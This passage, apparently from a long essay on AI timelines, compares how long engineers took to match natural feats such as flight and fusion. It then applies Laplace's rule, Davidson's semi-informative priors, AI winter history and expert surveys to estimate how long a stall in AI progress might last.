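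Imaging would be harder to speed up. Wellcome's plan for a mouse brain needs 20 electron microscopes for about five years. A human brain has around three thousand times the volume, so the same 20 microscopes would take some 15,000 years, and finishing in five would take 60,000 microscopes. Researchers hope to avoid this with expansion microscopy, which makes the tissue swell until its synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes. It can also label proteins that don't show up under electron microscopes.

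*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) gives a timeline only for small animals. It describes faithful emulation of brains with fewer than a million neurons as increasingly plausible, potentially within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's.

### What could defeat emulation

A map of a brain's wiring might not contain enough information to emulate it. Biologists have had the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, and it has only 302 neurons, but models of the worm still reproduce only particular behaviours. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but often not how strongly, or how the connections change with experience. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, helps to run a campaign with a $100,000 prize, still unclaimed, for the first person to read a non-trivial memory from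 a static map of a brain.

Recordings of living brains could supply the missing information, but no method has yet captured every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. To record a human brain this way, surgeons would have to reach billions of neurons without harming the patient. Zanichelli and colleagues expect detailed recordings to lag far behind maps for the foreseeable future, so modellers will have to infer what a neuron does from its shape, connections and proteins. Nobody knows how to do this reliably, or which details matter. If hormones and the brain's non-neuronal cells play a large part in thinking, the model will have to include them, and if it has to simulate individual molecules, the computing may become unaffordable.

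So emulation would still require some understanding. Researchers would not have to know how a brain reasons, but they would have to know how its cells work and be able to tell when a model was good enough. This is easier than finding the principles of intelligence because they can study cells in flies and mice. They could also test their answers by comparing the behavior of a model fly with that of a real one.

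Lack of interest may be as large an obstacle as any of these. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that emulations will probably never compete with purpose-built AI at intellectual work, and would be valuable mainly if a worldwide moratorium on AI gave emulation time to mature. A long stall in today's methods would give it the same time. It would also give companies a reason to hire many more people to work on emulation, although laws or public feeling might stop them from running a copy of a person.

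A working emulation would end a stall below the human level, since it could do whatever the original person could. Scientists could also pause it, copy it and alter its connections one at a time, and such experiments might reveal the learning algorithm that Byrnes is looking for.

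## How long did engineers take to match other things nature does?

The brain is only one of the examples in nature that prove something can be done. Birds showed that flight was possible, and the Sun shows that fusion is. Some bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into compounds plants can use, leaves store energy from sunlight as sugar, and living cells copy themselves. Engineers have tried to match all of these, so their record gives a rough idea of how long it can take to build something known to be possible.

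The first date in the table is when somebody had worked out, at least in outline, what an imitation would have to do. "Practical use" means that people relied on the result for something other than a demonstration.

| Natural process | Clear enough to aim at | First artificial success | Practical use | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | 1809: George Cayley describes rigid wings with a separate source of thrust | 1903: the Wright brothers fly | 1911: military scouting | aircraft carry far heavier loads than birds, and much faster |
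| Nitrogen fixation, as ammonia | 1888: Hermann Hellriegel and Hermann Wilfarth trace it to bacteria in plant roots | 1909: Fritz Haber makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen | 1913: BASF opens a factory at Oppau | synthetic fertiliser helps to feed about half the world |
| Fusion power | 1939: Hans Bethe works out the reactions in stars | 1951 in a bomb test; 2022 in a laboratory, with a net gain | none | no fusion plant supplies electricity |
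| Artificial photosynthesis | 1960: Robert Hill and Fay Bendall outline how leaves use light in two stages | 1972: Akira Fujishima and Kenichi Honda split water with light | none on a large scale | laboratory devices are more efficient than crops, but their fuel costs too much |
| Self-replicating machines | 1948: John von Neumann describes the logic | 2005: a robot at Cornell builds a copy from ready-made blocks | none | no machine makes all its own parts |

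Flight took 102 years from the first date to practical use. Making ammonia, as the bacteria do, took 25 years, although a factory in Norway was already fixing nitrogen by another method in 1905, after 17 years. Engineers have worked on the other three for between 66 and 87 years without reaching practical use.

### Flight: a wasteful design with a good engine

Cayley understood that a flying machine could have rigid wings and a separate source of thrust, but he had no engine light enough to provide it. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, argues that the engine remained the main obstacle for the rest of the century. He and a research assistant collected figures for the power and weight of early engines and compared them with bird muscle. The Wright brothers flew at about the time engines matched bird muscle. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment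 determined who invented the aeroplane but not the decade in which it was invented.

He guessed that power-to-weight ratio was the key before he had any data, which makes the result more impressive. But he couldn't find figures for many early engines, and for steam he often had only the weight of a whole locomotive, which makes the ratio for steam engines look lower than it was.

Powered flight took more than a good engine. Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, had an engine that weighed about the same as the Wrights' but produced about 52 horsepower, more than four times as much. His aircraft fell into the Potomac River twice in 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. The brothers had tested wing shapes in a homemade wind tunnel and learned to control gliders before they added a motor. Still, two teams tried within days of each other, which suggests that someone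 would have succeeded fairly soon once engines were good enough.

The Wright Flyer succeeded, but it was far less efficient than a bird. *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?*, by the research group AI Impacts, compares how many kilograms various animals and aircraft can move one metre per joule of energy. It gives 1.4 to 3.0 for a wandering albatross and 0.022 to 0.061 for the Wright Flyer, which makes the bird between 23 and 136 times as efficient. A Boeing 747-400, which first flew 85 years after the Wright Flyer, manages 0.39 to 0.83. The albatross is still roughly two to eight times as efficient as that, although the comparison doesn't count the energy the bird takes from the wind.

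The efficiency gap between flying animals and aircraft depends heavily on the measure. If weight is ignored, a monarch butterfly can fly at least 100 kilometres on a kilojoule, while a 747 flies about two millimetres. For small aircraft, the comparison is close. *Aerodynamic efficiency of gliding birds vs comparable UAVs* (Harvey and Inman, 2021) reviewed published measurements of gliding birds and drones of similar size, and found no definitive evidence that either was more efficient. Researchers tested the wings of museum hummingbirds against a 16-gram military helicopter and found that a typical hummingbird was about as good as the machine, according to Nature World News' *hummingbirds outperform tiny helicopters* (2014).

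Engineers matched the function of a bird's wing in 1903, but took about another century to come close to its efficiency. Airlines and armies used aeroplanes in the meantime, because an aeroplane that burned a lot of fuel was still useful.

### Fusion: a working example nobody can copy

Atomic nuclei repel each other, and they fuse only if they collide hard enough to get very close. In the Sun's core this happens at about 15 million °C. Gravity squeezes the core to about 260 billion times the air pressure at sea level and has held it together for billions of years. A reactor can't use gravity this way, so its fuel has to be much hotter. *What is Fusion, and Why Is It So Difficult to Achieve?*, by Chatzis and Barbarino, gives a figure of more than 100 million °C.

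Even a perfect copy of the Sun's core would make a poor power station. The Sun produces only about 277 watts per cubic metre at its centre, roughly as much as a compost heap, and it shines brightly only because it is enormous. At that rate, producing a gigawatt of heat would take 3.6 million cubic metres of plasma (the hot, electrically charged gas in which fusion happens), or a cube about 150 metres on each side. Fusion in the Sun is slow because a proton in its core typically takes about a billion years to fuse with another. Engineers instead use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen that fuse far more readily.

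This gives them a definite target. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, explain the Lawson criterion, which relates the energy a plasma yields to its density, its temperature and how long it keeps its heat. For deuterium and tritium to keep themselves hot, a common rule of thumb is:

n × T × τ ≥ 3 × 10²¹

Here n is the number of nuclei per cubic metre, T is the temperature in kiloelectronvolts (one kiloelectronvolt is about 11.6 million °C) and τ is the time in seconds. A plasma with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, far thinner than air, would have to hold its heat for two seconds at 15 kiloelectronvolts. Some machines use magnets to hold such a thin plasma, while others use lasers to crush a pellet of fuel until it is denser than lead, but only for a tiny fraction of a second.

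Physicists wanted to ignite fusion with a laser long before they knew how much energy it would take. In the 1960s, John Nuckolls of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory predicted that the laser would need about 1,000 joules. The laboratory's director, Kim Budil, said at an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026) that the laboratory built ever larger lasers for six decades before succeeding in 2022 with two million joules, two thousand times the original estimate.

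The 2022 experiment released more energy than the laser delivered to the fuel, but far less than a power station would need. TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) reports that the reaction released 3.15 megajoules, while the laser used about 422 megajoules of electricity. The reaction would have had to release 134 times as much energy to match that, and more to make up for losses in converting heat to electricity. Newer kinds of laser waste much less energy, so part of this gap should be fairly easy to close.

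Only the Livermore machine had achieved a net gain when *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) was published. The article explains why Commonwealth Fusion Systems, Shankland's employer, expects to be next. The company planned to start its magnetic machine, SPARC, within months, and the machine is designed to produce ten times as much energy as is put in. The company has reason to be optimistic because it needs investors, but it has already built and tested the powerful magnets that reviewers had doubted it could make.

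A working power station also needs walls that survive the radiation and a way to make its own tritium, which researchers have done only in the laboratory. Steven Cowley, director of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, told the Financial Times that he expects a pilot plant to produce net electricity by the late 2030s and a commercial plant around mid-century. If he is right, fusion will have taken about 110 years from Bethe's paper, slightly longer than flight took from Cayley's.

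### Does a complicated brain mean a hard problem?

Kokotajlo wrote mainly to answer people who think that human-level AI must be far off because the brain is so complex, mysterious and efficient. He argues that evolution produces things with these traits even when a simple, wasteful design would do the job. If a simple neural network ten times the size of a human brain were enough for transformative AI, he writes, the brain "would still look the way it does".

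The simple design could not have evolved, because birth and food supply already limit the size of the brain. An animal that needed ten times as much experience would probably die before it finished learning, so animals evolved instincts. Clever improvements evolve easily, because natural selection already acts on millions of animals over millions of generations. Kokotajlo adds that much of the brain's structure may serve to make animals want food and offspring, and have nothing to do with ability.

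The brain is about equally likely to be complicated whether or not a simple machine could match it, so its complexity should barely change anyone's estimate of how hard matching it is. This removes a reason for pessimism, but it isn't evidence that the problem is easy.

Kokotajlo accepts that there could be a better argument for long delays, but it would have to name a property of the brain and show both that AI needs it and that engineers won't find it soon after they have enough computing power. One candidate he considers is that people learn from far less data than machines do. He points out that an animal that wasted energy as aeroplanes do would die, yet aeroplanes work well. In 1895, a sceptic could plausibly have argued that flying machines had to be as efficient as birds, or that engineers would never learn to control them. But aeroplanes didn't need a bird's efficiency, and controlling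 them was easier than it looked.

Events since 2021 support him on this point. Language models still need vastly more text than a child does, but developers had enough text and computing power to make very capable systems.

Nitrogen fixation also fits his account. The Norwegian factory of 1905 imitated lightning rather than bacteria, by blowing air through an electric arc. This wasted so much energy that it made sense only where hydroelectric power was cheap. It was soon replaced by Haber's process, which forces nitrogen and hydrogen over a catalyst at around 500 °C and 200 times normal air pressure. BASF found a cheap catalyst by testing thousands of materials. Bacteria do the same job at soil temperature, with an enzyme whose exact workings chemists still dispute. Engineers didn't need to understand that enzyme because they could use heat, pressure and extensive testing instead.

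### Where more power doesn't solve the problem

Fusion is an unexpected kind of counterexample, because a star is much simpler than a bird. If something's complexity in nature is a poor guide to how hard it will be to engineer, so is its simplicity. Fusion researchers also followed Kokotajlo's recommendation by choosing an easier reaction than the Sun's and then increasing the power, but the power they needed kept growing.

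Waste is a much more serious problem for machines that produce energy. An aeroplane can burn fifty times as much energy as a bird and still deliver the mail, but a power station that uses more energy than it produces is useless, so engineers can't leave efficiency until later.

Self-replication is difficult for another reason. Von Neumann saw that a machine could reproduce if it carried a description of itself, followed the description to build a second machine, and then copied the description into that machine. The Cornell robot was a small tower of motorised cubes that could build another tower in about two and a half minutes. But people had to supply the cubes, each of which contained a motor and a chip that the robot couldn't make. To make chips it would need a chip factory, which it would also have to copy. Adding power or parts makes the task bigger, because the machine has to reproduce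 whatever is added. An *E. coli* bacterium can copy all its own parts in twenty minutes, and its complexity probably does reflect the difficulty of the job.

A technology can be delayed even after it matches nature's performance, as artificial photosynthesis has been. Crops typically store about 1% of the energy in the sunlight that falls on them, and since the 1990s laboratory devices have converted more than 10% into hydrogen. Lowering the cost has been slower, because the best devices use expensive materials and tend to corrode. A leaf grows from cheap ingredients, and the plant replaces it when it wears out. Engineers also have less need for an artificial leaf because they can make hydrogen with ordinary solar panels and a separate machine that splits water.

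As an example of a machine that needs little insight, Kokotajlo suggested that with engines a hundred times more powerful, anyone could fly a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and a low centre of gravity to keep it upright. Readers told him that a low centre of gravity doesn't stabilise such a craft, and he admitted the mistake. More power would still make the problem easier, but someone would have to learn how to keep the craft from tipping over.

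### How much can five cases show?

Five cases are too few to support a forecast. If the unfinished cases are counted by the years elapsed so far, the median delay from the table's first date to practical use is at least 78 years, but that figure depends heavily on the starting dates. If flight is measured from 1889, when Otto Lilienthal published his study of bird wings, its delay is 22 years instead of 102, and the median falls to at least 66. Measuring photosynthesis from 1912, when the chemist Giacomo Ciamician urged his colleagues to imitate plants, adds 48 years to its delay.

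The answer depends on the choice of cases as much as the choice of dates. People who expect AI soon usually cite flight, and those who expect a long wait cite fusion, but each became a favourite example because of how it turned out. Nobody has compiled a fair sample. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) describes a plan to do so, with 32 candidate tasks ranging from jumping to detecting sound. The group planned to measure how long engineers took to match evolution at each task, but it hasn't published any results. Kokotajlo also wanted such a study. He regards flight as weak evidence about AI, and thinks it would become strong evidence only if it proved to be typical.

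Engineers can take longer to match an ability that evolved several times than one that evolved once. Flight evolved at least four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. The enzyme that fixes nitrogen probably evolved only once, but chemists matched its function much faster than inventors learned to fly. The fact that human-level intelligence evolved only once is therefore little guide to how long engineers will need to match it.

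The answer also depends on what counts as a match. The satirical essay *Planes are still decades away from displacing most bird jobs* judges aircraft by everything birds can do and concludes that they can't even compete with a cuckoo chick. It mocks people who judge AI by everything a brain does, when a machine may be useful long before it can do all of it. The date of the comparison matters too. According to a remark quoted on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, solar power was several orders of magnitude worse than nature's version only a few decades ago.

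Years are also a poor measure of effort. The Wrights spent about $1,000 of their own money, and few other people were seriously trying to build an aeroplane. According to *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public* (Marshall, 2026), fusion companies have raised $14.2 billion since 2021. But for most of the years since 1939, fusion research depended on modest public budgets. A field with many more researchers might do the same work in much less time.

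### What the quick successes had in common

In flight and nitrogen fixation, the first useful machine could be very wasteful. Inventors could also test ideas quickly and cheaply with gliders or small samples of catalyst. The Wrights benefited from other people's decades of work on engines for cars and boats. Fusion researchers, by contrast, need huge machines to test their main ideas, have had to develop most of the equipment themselves, and can't sell a reactor that almost works.

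By these standards AI resembles flight and nitrogen fixation. Customers pay for systems that use far more energy and data than a brain does, and developers sold flawed versions for years while working on better ones. Researchers can try many ideas on small networks within hours, using chips first developed for video games. The brain also works on a small scale, which is why Moravec thought AI a safer bet than fusion.

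AI could become more like fusion in two ways. Some new ideas may show their value only in the largest training runs, which would make each failed attempt slow and expensive. Or AI may lack an ability that extra computing can't replace, as Byrnes believes is true of continual learning. The Wrights faced a problem of that second kind, because more horsepower could not help them control their aircraft, and they solved it with kites and gliders in about four years. Engineers have been trying since 1948 to work out how to build a machine that can make all its own parts.

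## How long could a stall last?

An existence proof can exclude "never" and still leave a wait of any length. A little arithmetic shows how much it changes a forecast.

### What 20 years of failure would show

Suppose that AI stalls below the human level for 20 years. The hazard rate is the chance that a discovery ends the stall in a given year if none has done so before. At a hazard rate of 5%, the chance of going 20 years without such a discovery is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.358.

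A sceptic starts with a 20% probability that the stall will never end and puts the other 80% on a hazard rate of 5%. If the stall can't end, 20 years of failure are certain. By Bayes' theorem, the sceptic's probability of "never" after those 20 years is:

0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.358) ≈ 41%

Someone who accepts the argument from the brain might start by giving "never" a probability of only 2%. After the same 20 years of stall, that probability rises to 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.358), or about 5%. This person now gives the stall a 38% chance of ending in the following decade, compared with the sceptic's 24%.

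Both of them assumed that they knew the hazard rate, which nobody does. Suppose an agnostic excludes "never" completely but gives equal odds to hazard rates of 5% and 0.5%. At the lower rate, 20 years of failure have a probability of 0.905, so failure is evidence for the lower rate:

0.905 ÷ (0.905 + 0.358) ≈ 72%

| Forecaster | Belief when the stall begins | Belief after 20 years | Chance that it ends in the next ten years |
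|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 20% "never", 80% a rate of 5% | 41% "never" | 24% |
| Believer | 2% "never", 98% a rate of 5% | 5% "never" | 38% |
| Agnostic | 50% a rate of 5%, 50% a rate of 0.5% | 72% a rate of 0.5% | 15% |

The agnostic is certain that the stall will end, but is the least hopeful of the three about the next decade. The agnostic's median wait was about 35 years at the start, and after 20 years of failure it is another 74. Ruling out "never" only moved the probability to "very slowly", and the brain's existence doesn't help the agnostic choose between an annual chance of 5% and one of 0.5%.

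### Laplace's rule of succession

A forecaster with no idea of the hazard rate can use a rule devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace in the eighteenth century. It starts by treating every rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely. After n years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1 ÷ (n + 2), and the chance of still waiting after k more years is:

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 1 + k)

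After 20 years of failure, this chance drops to one half when k is 21, so the median further wait is about as long as the wait so far. Lindy's law, which Alexander uses, has almost the same formula. The chance of waiting forever is zero, because the fraction approaches zero as k grows. But it shrinks slowly, and the chance of waiting more than 189 further years is still 10%.

The average further wait is infinite, because it equals the sum of the chances of still waiting after 0, 1, 2 and more years (1 + 21/22 + 21/23 and so on), which grows without limit. If every wait longer than 1,000 years counts as 1,000, the average is about 82 years. With a cap of a million years, it is about 227 years. So a forecaster can be certain of eventual success and still have no upper limit on the delay.

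Laplace illustrated his rule with the sunrise. He assumed the world was 5,000 years old and asked how likely the sun was to rise again after rising on 1,826,213 mornings in a row. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), he immediately added that the rule applies only to someone who knows nothing about why the sun rises, a warning that many of his critics ignored.

The same warning applies to rules that predict how long something will last from its age alone. The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed one in 1993, and *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* points out that under this rule Gott, then 46, had a one-in-three chance of living past 139. Nobody believes that, because people know roughly how long humans live. AI research has natural time scales too, such as the few years it takes to train a researcher or build a data centre, and a good forecast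 should take them into account.

Laplace's rule also gives no probability to a hazard rate of exactly zero. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) describes how the biologist Haldane changed this by reserving some probability for a pattern that always holds. If the probability that success never comes starts at 50%, n years of failure raise it to (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), which is 95% after 20 years. Even if it starts at 2%, it rises to 30% over the same period, compared with 5% in the believer's calculation. It rises this much because Laplace's rule starts with a 50% chance of success in the first year, which makes a long run of failures very unlikely unless success is impossible.

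### Davidson's repairs

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, set out to correct that optimistic start. He asked what someone should believe about when AGI will arrive if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI since the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which most people regard as the start of the field, and that nobody had yet succeeded. By Laplace's rule, the people at that conference should have seen a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. Counting in months instead of years would have raised the 91% to 99%.

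Davidson's version lets the forecaster choose four things:

- the chance of success on the first trial;
- how quickly that estimate should change as failures accumulate;
- the date when serious trials began;
- what counts as a trial.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example of the second choice. Someone who starts with an estimated 1 in 100 chance of success and sees 100 failures could lower the estimate to 1 in 200, or only to 1 in 110 if they were more confident in it originally.

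With the setting Davidson prefers, if the chance of success on the first trial is 1/N, it falls to 1/(N + n) after n failures. For one-year trials, he put N between 100 and 1,000, with a central value of 300. His evidence included a list of 11 ambitious goals that scientists and engineers had achieved, with a median time of 75 years.

The formula shows why people can draw very different lessons from the same stall. Someone who began with a 1 in 20 chance of success each year would cut it to 1 in 40 after 20 years of failure, and would then estimate a median wait of 39 more years. Someone who began with 1 in 300 would move only to 1 in 320, because they already expected failure.

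Davidson's central forecast was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100, and other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036. He started with a 10% probability that AGI is impossible, or 20% in his most pessimistic case. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 300, the 64 years of failure from 1956 to 2020 raise that 10% only to about 12%. The brain is a reason to start below 10%, but not at zero, because Davidson's definition requires AGI to do mental work as cheaply as people do, so he counts AGI as impossible even if it could be built but would be too expensive.

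He deliberately ignored how capable AI had become, which many people regard as the best evidence available, so the rapid progress since 2021 is a good reason to depart from his numbers. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* also objected that nobody can point to a clear first trial, which is a serious problem during a stall. If progress stopped in 2030, a forecaster using Laplace's rule in 2035 would get a median wait of 6 more years by counting from the start of the stall, but 80 by counting from 1956.

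### What could change the hazard rate?

The chance of a discovery that would end a stall depends on how many ideas people test. Suppose that chance is 1% in the first year and then changes in proportion to research effort. If effort stays the same, there is an 18% chance that the stall ends within 20 years. If effort grows by 10% a year, the chance is 44%, and if it shrinks by 10% a year, the chance is 8%.

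Computing power is part of that effort, because researchers need it for experiments. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, host Rob Wiblin says that the world's supply of AI computing triples each year, while the number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only about 20%. Companies make up part of the difference by diverting chips from phones, games and personal computers. By 2030 AI will use so large a share of all chips that this can't continue at the same pace.

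In one of his definitions of a trial, Davidson counted each 1% increase in the computing used for the largest AI system as one trial. By that definition, fivefold growth in a year makes about 162 trials, while 20% growth makes only 18. Growth probably wouldn't fall to 20%, since chips also get better, but a stall that began in 2032 could well last longer than one that began in 2027.

The number of researchers might also fall during a stall, if investors lost patience. In a comment on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, one reader takes the past growth in interest in AGI as a sign that it is near. This assumes that interest will keep growing until AGI arrives, which a long stall could easily prevent. If the number of people who wonder when AGI will come did keep doubling until then, about half of them would live during the last doubling, so anyone who wonders would probably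 be close to its arrival.

AI systems might do much of the research themselves. They could be useful even without becoming more capable, because a company can run more copies of the same model each year as computing gets cheaper. Wiblin cites an analysis of software tasks in which a model's work cost about 3% of what a person's would. At that rate, a company could let the model work about thirty times as long on an important problem for no more than a person's wage.

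METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, recently estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone is multiplying the pace by 1.7. Applying the same factor to a hazard rate of 5% a year would raise it to 8.5% and cut the median wait from about 14 years to about 8.

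METR measured progress with methods that are working, so its result might not apply to a stall, which would begin when those methods stopped working. A thousand copies of a model also share the same blind spots. Wiblin adds that if the supply of chips limits experiments, a company that replaced all its researchers with AI might only double its rate of progress, although a tenfold or twentyfold increase is also possible.

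Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the process in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That is a good reason to doubt that this process will prevent every stall. But AI systems could end a stall by helping to find a single good idea, which requires much less than a self-sustaining explosion does.

### Two winters and a 43-year wait

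AI has had two long slumps in funding and interest, which researchers call AI winters. The first followed a decade of overconfident promises. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had achieved far less than its supporters predicted, and most British universities soon lost their AI funding. The American military research agency DARPA made large cuts to its own AI funding in 1974.

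The commercial success of expert systems ended that winter around 1980. Companies used these programs to apply hundreds or thousands of handwritten rules to a narrow job. One of them, XCON, worked out which parts each customer's computer needed at the Digital Equipment Corporation, and saved the company tens of millions of dollars a year. Japan then started a ten-year project to build a new generation of computers, and Britain and the United States spent heavily to keep up.

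But expert systems were expensive to maintain and failed badly in situations their rules didn't cover. The market for the specialized computers that ran them collapsed in 1987, and DARPA cut its spending again. This second winter ended gradually in the 1990s, as researchers turned to statistical methods that learned from data and cheaper computers made those methods useful.

Each AI winter lasted roughly six to ten years, but neural networks stalled for much longer. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of the simplest neural networks. A network with a single layer of adjustable connections can't learn to tell whether exactly one of two switches is on. Networks with more layers can, but nobody then had a good way to train them, and Minsky and Papert suspected that research on them would be unproductive. Most researchers moved to other methods.

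The missing method, backpropagation, appeared almost at once. Seppo Linnainmaa published its mathematics in 1970, but he wasn't writing about neural networks. In 1986, 16 years later, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams persuaded many researchers that it could train networks with several layers. LeCun's networks were reading handwritten cheques in the 1990s, but other methods did better on most tasks, because neural networks needed more data and computing power than anyone had.

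By 2012 researchers had enough labelled data and computing power to train large neural networks. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained one, AlexNet, on 1.2 million labelled photographs in about six days, using two graphics cards made for video games. In that year's ImageNet contest it got 15% of the pictures wrong, while the next-best entry got 26% wrong. Within a few years most of the field had switched to neural networks.

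AlexNet came 43 years after *Perceptrons*. For the first 17 of those years, researchers lacked a training method, although one was in print for most of that time. For the other 26, they lacked data and fast computers. A future stall is unlikely to involve another 26-year wait for hardware, since the computers now exist. It could still last 17 years if the right idea is in a paper that nobody connects with AI, though far more people would now be looking for it.

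AI kept improving in other ways during the winters and the 43 years, so neither was strictly a stall. In 1997, for example, a computer beat the world chess champion. The winters had more to do with money than with ability, and a modern stall would start with much more money coming in. In 1974 AI had almost no paying customers. In July 2026 80,000 Hours reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for combined annual revenue of more than $200 billion by the end of the year. Customers would still pay for models that had stopped improving, and some of that money could fund research. But companies are spending about $600 billion on AI equipment this year in the hope of much more revenue, so a stall would still ruin many investors.

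Someone who used Laplace's rule in 1990 would have got the right year for the end of the wait. *Perceptrons* was then 21 years old, so the median further wait was 22 years, which gives 2012. The same rule would have given 1990 if used in 1979, and 2042 if used in 2005. Its median is almost exactly right for anyone who uses it halfway through a wait, but they can't know at the time that they are halfway.

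### Would a new idea come quickly?

People who expect a short stall think laboratories already have plenty of ideas to try. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* adds that companies have little reason to risk an untested method while language models are still improving, so some promising ideas may go untried until there is a stall. *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* quotes the investor Paul Graham's observation that AI insiders believe they still need several new discoveries but expect to make them at the same rate as before.

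Byrnes doubts that language models will lead to AGI, but in 2025 he argued from history that AI could still advance quickly. Large language models had not existed seven years earlier, and deep learning had been a backwater thirteen years earlier. Until 2019 experts couldn't build a system that passed an eighth-grade science test. AI could solve research-level mathematics problems less than ten years later, a shorter gap than someone in 2000 might reasonably have expected. Byrnes also argued that the next paradigm could develop faster, because researchers now have far more chips, better software and more experience.

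This is good evidence about how quickly a new method can improve once people take it up, but much weaker evidence about how long they will take to find one. Byrnes himself thought that AGI was probably more than ten years away. He was arguing with a physicist who expected a much longer wait and said that AI winters had lasted 30 years. The recognised winters were much shorter, but Byrnes's argument did not depend on that. He accepted that AI might stall for 30 years and objected only to being extremely confident that it would.

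Others hold that nobody can predict when a conceptual breakthrough will come. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that people can't predict the future growth of knowledge, because anyone who could say today what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. The physicist David Deutsch has applied this reasoning to technology. *A Bear Case*, written in early 2025, argues that no known way of improving AI will lead to AGI, and its author says he doesn't know how long the remaining progress will take.

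Popper's argument shows that nobody can describe an undiscovered idea in advance, but forecasters can still estimate when someone will find it. Insurers similarly predict how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. But insurers have records of thousands of fires, while AI has had only a few paradigm changes, so forecasters should spread their probabilities over a very wide range of dates.

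The case for decades depends on what a stall would reveal. 80,000 Hours reports that some people in the industry still think superintelligence is 15 to 25 years away, and lists four uncertainties that divide them from those who expect it in 2028. Nobody knows:

- how many different skills AI needs before it can improve itself without people;
- whether it lacks some crucial ability, such as original insight, that present methods can hardly teach;
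- how much practice on tasks with checkable answers improves its work on other tasks;
- how much faster research would go if AI did all of it.

A stall would suggest that the pessimists were right about at least one of these. If AI lacked a crucial ability and growth in computing had also slowed, laboratories could try all their existing ideas within a few years and still be stuck. A wait of decades would be quite plausible. If a stall began soon, while many methods were still untested and computing was growing quickly, a few years would be a better guess. Nobody can tell which case will apply before a stall happens, so a range is more useful than a single median.

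### Surveys and the newest forecasts

The share of experts who answer "never" depends heavily on the question. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016; reposted 2025) collects several polls. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth meeting, 41% of respondents said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. In their own survey in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Only about 4% said the chance of such a machine would never reach 50%.

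The results differ partly because different people answered and partly because the questions were different. A machine might do most jobs without simulating every aspect of a human mind. The brain is evidence against "never" in both cases, but the 4% is more relevant than the 41% for forecasting a stall in useful ability.

The wording of a question also affects the dates people forecast. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some when AI could, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the 50% date was 2116. The two achievements are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap shows that many respondents did not have a settled view.

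A comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* supports its doubts with the 2116 date and a survey of superforecasters (people with excellent records in general forecasting), whose median date for AGI was 2081. But those surveys are now old, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on several tests of AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group in which half expected human-level AI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Many were young AI professionals, and people who work on AI because they expect it to matter soon are a biased sample.

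The institute also runs a regular panel of experts. One question asked them what share of the panel would later choose each description of AI progress by 2030. The average expert answered 23% for very rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, with AI remaining a useful assistant. *Introducing LEAP* first reported these figures as the chances of each outcome, but readers objected that they aren't simple probabilities. Slow progress also isn't the same as a stall.

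Individual forecasts have moved quickly, and in both directions. In August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered its estimate of the chance that AI could do all AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and gave a 45% chance by the start of 2033. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

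In the newest forecast, from 10 November, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues all expect that AI able to replace the world's best AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up research influenced them most. They warn that they published quickly and may have made errors, but they doubt that any would change their main conclusion.

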